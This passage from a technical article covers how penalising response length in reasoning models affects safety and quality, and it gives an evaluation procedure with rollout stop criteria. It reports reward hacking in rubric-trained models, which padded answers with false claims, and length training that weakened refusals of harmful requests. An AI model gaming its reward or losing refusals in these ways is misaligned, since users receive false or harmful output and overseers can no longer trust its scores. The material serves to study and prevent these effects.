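| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised |
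|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 (exact) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, original | 21.5% | – | 51.0% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 (exact) | 20.3% | – | 34.6% |

The same training method weakened refusals in one model and the other model's recognition of unanswerable questions. It also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual exam by 2.3 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

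Length pressure may not be the whole cause. Zeng and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting point, not with one given the same training without the length target, and more training on mathematics could weaken refusals by itself. They also show that the loss isn't inevitable. Preference training designed to protect safety shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses, and it raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2% on one starting model.

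Their combined score is a warning about mixing safety with token savings. It squares the ratio of new to old performance and multiplies it by the square root of the reduction in length:

$$E = \left(\frac{\text{new performance}}{\text{old performance}}\right)^2 \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}}$$

A score above 1 is supposed to indicate a net benefit. A shortened version of QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1.02 even though its share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, because roughly halving the length of its reasoning offset that drop in the score.

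### Requests that call for detail

Bu and colleagues showed that removing length bias can make a reward model worse on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. A token penalty has the same weakness, and it makes the problem worse if the reward model already gives long correct answers lower scores, as some recent ones do.

Asking for very short text tends to lower its quality. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models for text of set lengths. Quality was most often poor at the shortest lengths, peaked around 512 or 1,024 words, and then declined slightly. A token penalty that pushes every answer towards the shortest length would therefore hurt essays and reports even if it did not harm factual replies.

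More detail isn't always better, however. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against checklists that mostly rewarded including particular points. Answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims, but also more false ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) tested models on images and found that long reasoning helped on a caption benchmark that rewards covering everything in the picture, but not on one that rewards getting the details right. As with the biographies discussed earlier, whether extra length appears to help depends on whether the oracle measures coverage or precision.

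### How to check a penalised model

The following procedure combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the other findings:

1. Train models at several penalty weights, including zero, for the same number of steps. Repeat at least the zero weight and the intended weight with different random seeds.
2. Sample fresh answers from every model, on prompts that weren't used in training.
3. Have the quality oracle label the answers.
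4. Split the results by difficulty and by how much detail the request calls for.
5. Measure confidence, sycophancy, formatting, refusals and omissions as well as length.
6. Compare the results across penalty weights, and decide.

Comparing the penalized model with one trained with the penalty weight set to zero separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the training. Zeng and colleagues' comparison lacked this control. Lamparth and colleagues also advise repeating the test from a second starting model, because the same correction can succeed on one and fail on another.

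The oracle must be independent of the reward used in training. A developer who relies on a judge calibrated to the oracle also needs to run the residual test described earlier.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts competition questions into three difficulty groups by how often the original model solves them: up to 25% of the time, 25% to 75%, and above 75%. The attempts used for sorting should be separate from those used in the comparison. Otherwise, questions that the original model failed by bad luck land in the hard group, and the penalised model seems to improve there. The same paper compares accuracy in the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question. It ignores which half was more accurate, but recording this gives the warning sign that Wang and colleagues describe.

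The test needs both requests that a few words can answer, such as the prompts from Borisov and colleagues, and requests that need longer answers, such as those for explanations, plans or medical advice. Experts can grade omissions by the harm they could do, as in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). Its scale for medical answers treats leaving out an emergency warning sign as most serious, followed by leaving out a dose or a common side effect, and then what to do if symptoms persist.

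Evaluators can easily test confidence by asking the model for a probability with each factual answer, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Their "Are you sure?" test covers one form of sycophancy. A program can check formatting by counting headings, lists and bold text.

Comparing quality across penalty weights helps to find the cause of a drop in quality. If quality is lower at the intended weight than with no penalty, but higher at a smaller weight, the intended penalty was too strong. If every positive weight lowers quality, the longer responses probably contained something useful, and the developer needs a different kind of penalty, such as a gated one or one that targets unnecessary steps.

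The penalty weight used for evaluation also sets the largest acceptable drop in score. At 1 point per 1,000 tokens, saving 2,500 tokens justifies losing at most 2.5 points. On AIME 2024, the Kimi-style penalty saved about 2,500 tokens but lowered the score by nearly 12 points.

Detecting a loss of that size takes many labels. Suppose two equally accurate models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on 15%. A margin of error of ±2.5 points then requires about 920 questions in each group, by the standard-error formula given earlier for padded pairs. With 200 expert-labelled answers, the margin is ±5.4 points. These margins exclude variation between training runs, which in the trivia experiment was larger than the sampling error.

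A developer can catch the worst failures before training ends. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* counts a run as collapsed when its reasoning falls below a set length (500 tokens for one set of mathematics problems) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. A developer would want to pause the run as soon as length and accuracy both fall below those levels, rather than wait the 200 steps used in the paper's definition.

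The rollout should stop if oracle-measured quality on fresh answers falls by more than the accepted amount in any group, even if the overall average does not. It should also stop if confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, if refusals of harmful requests become reliably less common, or if dangerous omissions become more common. Token savings should not offset these failures. If the margin of error includes an unacceptable loss, the result doesn't count as a pass, and the developer needs more labels or more training runs.

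A model that passes these checks should still reach users gradually. After its tests missed the problem with the word limit, Anthropic adopted broader evaluations, waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might trade away some of a model's ability.
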